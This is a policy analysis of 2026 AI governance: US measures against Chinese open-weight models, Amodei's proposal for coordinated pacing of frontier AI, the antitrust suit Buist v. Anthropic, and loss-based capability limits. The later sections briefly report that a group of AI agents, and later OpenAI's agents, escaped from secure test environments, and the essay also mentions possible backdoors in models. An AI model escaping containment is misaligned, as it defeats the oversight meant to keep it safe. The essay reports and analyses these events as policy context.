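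In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation in a joint advisory. The advisory only partly fits Ball's prediction, because it was about copying from American developers, not backdoors that might harm a buyer. A bill in Congress fits better. It would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* reported that Senator Tom Cotton had asked the Commerce Department to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese models. His letter said the models might contain backdoors and that audits gave limited assurance.

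On November 20, the Republican chairmen of the House homeland security and China committees published the results of an investigation they had begun in April. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairmen studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere, and found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best.

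The chairmen compared the situation to Huawei's. American carriers bought its network equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because carriers needed years to replace Huawei's equipment, while the chairmen wrote that replacing an AI model can take months. Their concern about tracing the models was stronger, since a company can modify and rename a Chinese model and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from.

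The chairmen also warned that Chinese developers would raise prices once customers depended on them. Stout had doubted that a company could raise prices after giving its models away. But the chairmen pointed to new licenses that require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and K3's output price was nearly four times its predecessor's. Customers can keep using the older weights they have downloaded, which limits the terms a developer can impose on them, but they would fall behind as new models came out.

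*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes the report's 12 recommendations, which include an American open-weight initiative, records of which models a product contains, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a bar on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen didn't recommend banning Chinese models from all private business, and in early December, American companies could still legally download and run them.

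### Applying the five questions

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would have cost American startups more than the headlines about K3 suggested, because many of them could use Chinese models cheaper than K3. A startup that runs 100,000 tasks a month would pay about $94,000 with K3, $32,000 with GLM-5.2 and $104,000 with Sol. Switching to Sol would cost it an extra $10,000 a month if it had been using K3, but $72,000 if it had been using GLM-5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic would receive some of that money. Mandatory testing, by contrast, would most burden open-weight developers and the customers of any model that failed.

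Restrictions based on nationality are a poor way to target dangerous models, since an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as useful to a criminal. They make more sense as protection against backdoors or dependence on a hostile government. Amodei's test would target dangerous models much better, because it would cover Claude and exempt weak models whatever their origin. But whoever sets the passing standard could still favor closed models more than the risk justified, which is why Mishcon de Reya didn't want AI labs to set it alone.

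Anthropic gave up some goodwill by refusing to sign a popular letter, which is modest evidence that it believed its objections. The sacrifice seems to have been limited, because Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* found that business customers were still paying premium prices for Claude. Anthropic had also released no open-weight models, so it would lose nothing if they became harder to release. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing the letter, and Nvidia and the startups gave up nothing.

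Milder measures were available. Stout wanted closed developers to secure their APIs better, since they can spot suspicious accounts long before a regulator can, and argued that protecting them from open-weight competition would reward poor security. The government could also have tested open-weight models and published the results without blocking any release. This would have given buyers better information than a vague warning about backdoors, but it couldn't have kept a dangerous model away from criminals.

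The threats didn't visibly reduce risky conduct. Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule, five days after the White House accusation, and Zhipu released a more dangerous model within about two months. These releases show how little the US government could do alone about weights released in China. They aren't evidence that mandatory tests would fail, because nobody had imposed any.

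## Proposals by leading developers to slow down together, 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together. His plan would limit Anthropic as well as its rivals, unlike a ban on Chinese models or a cutoff of xAI. But competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, and within a week four customers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

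### Amodei's three steps

The idea already had support inside the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

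In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for going further. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, largely because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that more capable models with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He didn't want companies to stop training models. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical abilities, and proposed three steps:

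1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress."
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they can find ways to verify compliance.

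Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Evaluators can find out whether a company is slowing down, but they don't make it slow down. The essay therefore put no limit on Anthropic's progress until others agreed to one.

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging." He wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

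He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and an agreement removes that risk. This is a good argument for coordination if the danger is real. Cartels work the same way, since each member can hold back only if it trusts the others to do the same.

### How the other companies and the White House responded

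Altman, Musk and Hassabis all reacted favorably on the day the essay appeared. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, although it would welcome consistent federal safety requirements. The next day OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

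Each company had something to gain. Musk said SpaceXAI was behind, so a limit on the leaders would have given it time to catch up. Google could rely on its advertising income during a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic risked losing their lead but stood to save money on training.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy." On September 29 he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covered internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei, who had asked for nearly the opposite of pressing ahead, later praised the accord for advocating steps similar to embedded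 evaluators.

### Why agreements get stricter treatment

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, covers agreements between companies. It can apply even if none of them is close to having a monopoly, whereas a claim over one company's refusal to supply usually requires that the company have a monopoly or be close to one. Customers can turn to rivals when one company holds back, but they may have nowhere else to go if the rivals have agreed to do the same.

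Courts treat price-fixing and simple agreements to limit output as automatically illegal. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason," weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. No court has decided which standard applies to an agreement to slow AI progress, but three older disputes are relevant.

In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court answered that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The AI companies would have to make a similar argument to defend an agreement to slow down together.

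The US government sued the big American carmakers in 1969 for agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaner diesel exhaust. The carmakers had slowed an improvement that protected the public, while the AI companies would be slowing one that might endanger it, so the public interest may favor their agreement. It would still be an agreement among competitors on how fast to improve their products.

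The third dispute is over whether government approval would protect developers from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and gone along with it. An accord with a friendly White House would therefore give developers much weaker protection than an exemption passed by Congress.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might block a coordinated pause. In comments to US antitrust agencies, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, took a more favorable view of cooperation between competitors. It thought the main question was whether a collaboration would harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Joint safety research could easily pass that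 test, but a promise by developers to improve their models more slowly would have trouble because it is meant to suppress some innovation.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The four customers filed their suit in a federal court in California on September 18. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent other American subscribers. They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly "than competition would otherwise produce" makes those subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

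Their evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports, and includes no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance of a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. According to Vanderpool, they also rely on the July statement, whose signers mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

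The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' fears are fake. Under the 1978 ruling they may not need to, because a sincere belief that competition is dangerous isn't a defense.

Proving an agreement will be harder. An executive who praises an essay hasn't necessarily promised anything, and nobody announced a speed, a starting date or a way to punish cheating. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, but the companies may have spent those weeks on safety tests. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the models improved more slowly than they otherwise would have, and that subscribers lost money as a result.

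The coal and railroad cases established that antitrust law generally lets companies ask the government for restrictions. The plaintiffs accept this and don't object to the companies seeking regulation or even an exemption. If Congress imposed the same slowdown, the plaintiffs would probably have no case. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, who has a professional interest in winning, said AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" controlled its safety, which is an argument for public rules, not for faster progress.

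The court had not certified a class by October 3, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), so the suit had not yet tested any of these arguments.

### What an exemption would allow

The companies' "safety conversations" could include three quite different things:

- One company could warn the others about a danger, such as the way a group of agents escaped from a test environment. This is usually legal already.
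- Several companies could write a common safety test. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and would look harder if they used the test to shut out a competitor.
- They could promise not to pass a certain limit. Only this would directly slow anyone down, and it is the hardest to defend.

Bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 dealt with sharing information about AI risks. When the customers sued in September, they said Congress had enacted no exemption. A 2015 cybersecurity law let companies exchange details of cyber threats without antitrust liability, but it didn't let them fix prices, divide up markets or discuss future competitive plans. A similar law for AI would protect a company that warned its rivals about a dangerous model, but not an agreement to delay the next one.

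Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and discussed how to structure safety talks without one. Hanley has worked for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns for tougher antitrust enforcement, so he has a policy commitment but no obvious financial interest. Altman's reply to Amodei gives Hanley and Rao's charge some support, because if OpenAI could start the work without an exemption, the companies would need one mainly for the agreements that antitrust law exists to prevent.

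But uncertainty about antitrust law can also discourage useful cooperation. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may stop labs from testing models together even if the benefits are clear. A possible compromise, set out in Lawfare, is for the antitrust agencies to state in guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would reduce the legal risk of joint research without allowing labs to agree on how fast to develop AI.

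### A leader, a follower and an entrant

The effect on competition depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a leader's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability, a follower's scores 90 and a new entrant's scores 60. The leader and the follower each gain 2 points a month. The entrant gains 3, because copying known methods is easier than inventing new ones. The table gives their scores after a year.

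| Rule | Leader | Follower | Entrant | Leader's lead over follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 124 | 114 | 96 | 10 |
| Nobody may pass 106 | 106 | 106 | 96 | 0 |
| Nobody may gain more than 1 point a month | 112 | 102 | 72 | 10 |
| Nobody may pass 106 without approved safeguards, and only the leader gets approval, after six months | 118 | 106 | 96 | 12 |

A fixed cap stops the leader after three months and the follower after eight, so the leader loses its advantage. The entrant can keep growing for about 15 months. After that, it can match the others but can't win customers with a better model.

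A speed limit preserves the ranking and keeps the leader 40 points ahead of the entrant, which would otherwise have narrowed the gap to 28. If the leader has the largest safety team and qualifies first, conditional approval can leave it further ahead of the follower than it would have been without any rule.

Even the fixed cap could be profitable for the leader. Suppose each point of its lead over the follower earns it $1 billion a year, and it spends $20 billion a year on improving its models. Once the follower catches up, the leader loses $10 billion a year. If it can cut its spending on improvements by $15 billion, it gains $5 billion a year overall, while its customers get a model that scores 106 instead of 124. Under the speed limit, the leader keeps the $10 billion and may also save on training.

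A limit could still be a good idea. If models above 110 could cause a catastrophe that nobody yet knew how to prevent, the delay might be worth far more than the lost customers. As with the safety rule in the first worked example, the companies' profits don't show whether the delay is worthwhile.

A follower that stays outside the agreement would benefit most. If a Chinese developer started at 90 and kept gaining 2 points a month, it would score 114 after a year, ahead of both companies that had accepted the cap. This helps explain why Amodei's plan combines pacing with continued limits on chip exports to China. The combination makes sense for safety, because a cap does little good if another developer exceeds it. It would also protect the companies that had slowed down from the rival most likely to overtake them.

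### Who should decide

Dave Karpf of George Washington University agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but thought Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His own summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf has no apparent stake in the companies, though he often critiques technology executives' manifestos.

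The share sale is weak evidence of insincerity, because delaying it wouldn't necessarily have slowed any research. After the sale, public shareholders might tolerate a slowdown that also binds competitors, but they would have more reason to object if Anthropic slowed down alone.

Karpf's more damaging criticism compares METR with bank regulators. Amodei had cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf answered that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. A critical report could embarrass Anthropic, but METR can't fine the company or stop a training run.

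Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly answers this objection. He outlined a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he opposed letting the law override most state rules or protect companies from liability. A company that mainly wanted protection from competition and lawsuits would probably have asked for both.

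The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on those points but objected that Anthropic was itself racing toward superintelligence, which encouraged others to race. Amodei conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field," but said a leader has more influence over other companies' standards. He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so sets it back in the short term.

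### OpenAI's proposal to limit models by how well they predict text

In November OpenAI suggested what the companies might measure. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private test code was about 0.99. That is a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1.

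Pachocki published these figures on November 22 and proposed limits based on them. Labs wouldn't pass a limit until they had reached a milestone in monitoring their models' behavior. Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed agreed limits of this kind on November 30 but named no outside body to check compliance. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost."

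Loss has an advantage over the computing thresholds in state laws because it also reflects better training methods. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) preferred it for that reason. Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate, but he thought the measure was incomplete and easy to game. It covers only the first stage of training, not the later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems by rewarding good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone would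 push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path."

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* supports part of this. It estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If this applied to the leading labs, which Ivanov considered far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of improvement. The leader in the example would still gain about 1 point a month after reaching the cap.

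The measure could be easy to game. A developer could stay outside a limit based on code by leaving most code out of the first stage of training and teaching it later. The finished product would write code well even though the raw model predicted it badly.

### Whom each measure would favor

| Measure | Who would have the most room | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after the first stage of training | Developers strong in reinforcement learning | Each lab tests on its own code |
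| Computing used in training | Developers with efficient methods | Misses better methods |
| Score on tests of ability | Developers whose strengths the tests miss | Nobody can run the tests until the model exists |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Developers with many human researchers | Labs may count the work differently |
| Quality of monitoring | Developers with large safety teams | Somebody has to decide whose methods count |

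In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides up its computing. A limit on the share of research done by AI would address Amodei's fear of self-improving AI more directly than a limit on loss. It would also hurt a startup with 20 researchers that used AI agents to compete with a lab with 2,000.

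Nobody outside the companies can tell whether OpenAI chose a measure that favors it, or whether Kaplan objected to one that would hurt Anthropic. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a limit of 0.70 might stop one well before the other. A shared test that an independent body kept secret would fix this. It would also make the limit easier to enforce, because a company couldn't choose its own questions.

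Kaplan described Pachocki's idea as one that labs could adopt individually, and a company may set its own limit without violating section 1. But if each company adopts the same limit after a rival publicly proposes it, the plaintiffs in *Buist* would probably call that another offer and acceptance.

### The five questions

A slowdown would make customers wait longer for better models. A fixed cap would take away the leaders' advantage, whereas a speed limit or conditional approval could burden followers and entrants more than leaders. Neither Amodei's September essay nor OpenAI's November proposal settled these details, so it is too early to say that the companies designed their proposals to hurt smaller rivals.

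A limit on the most capable models would match the danger more closely than a revenue threshold does, though the match would be weaker if the limit ignored reinforcement learning or did not cover Chinese developers. The limit would also do nothing about less capable models with poor safeguards.

The companies had given up fairly little by early December. Anthropic had accepted evaluators and OpenAI had published sensitive figures. OpenAI's September pause is better evidence of sincerity if it was as expensive as Altman and Brockman said, but general caution wasn't the only reason for it. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI was pausing training after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. An agreed slowdown requires less sacrifice than a pause by one company, since no company loses ground to the other signatories.

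Sharing warnings, writing joint tests and admitting evaluators are milder than an agreed limit, and none requires competitors to agree on how fast to improve their models. These steps may not be enough if AI is speeding up its own development as quickly as Amodei fears. If a limit is needed, one set by Congress would carry less risk of collusion than one the companies negotiated privately, but it would take longer, and companies could still lobby over its details.

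No agreed limit was in force by early December, so no change in conduct could be attributed to one. OpenAI's pause shows that a developer can slow down alone for a short time. If the companies adopt a limit, the first useful evidence will be whether a developer that reaches it delays a profitable model, and whether an outsider can confirm why.
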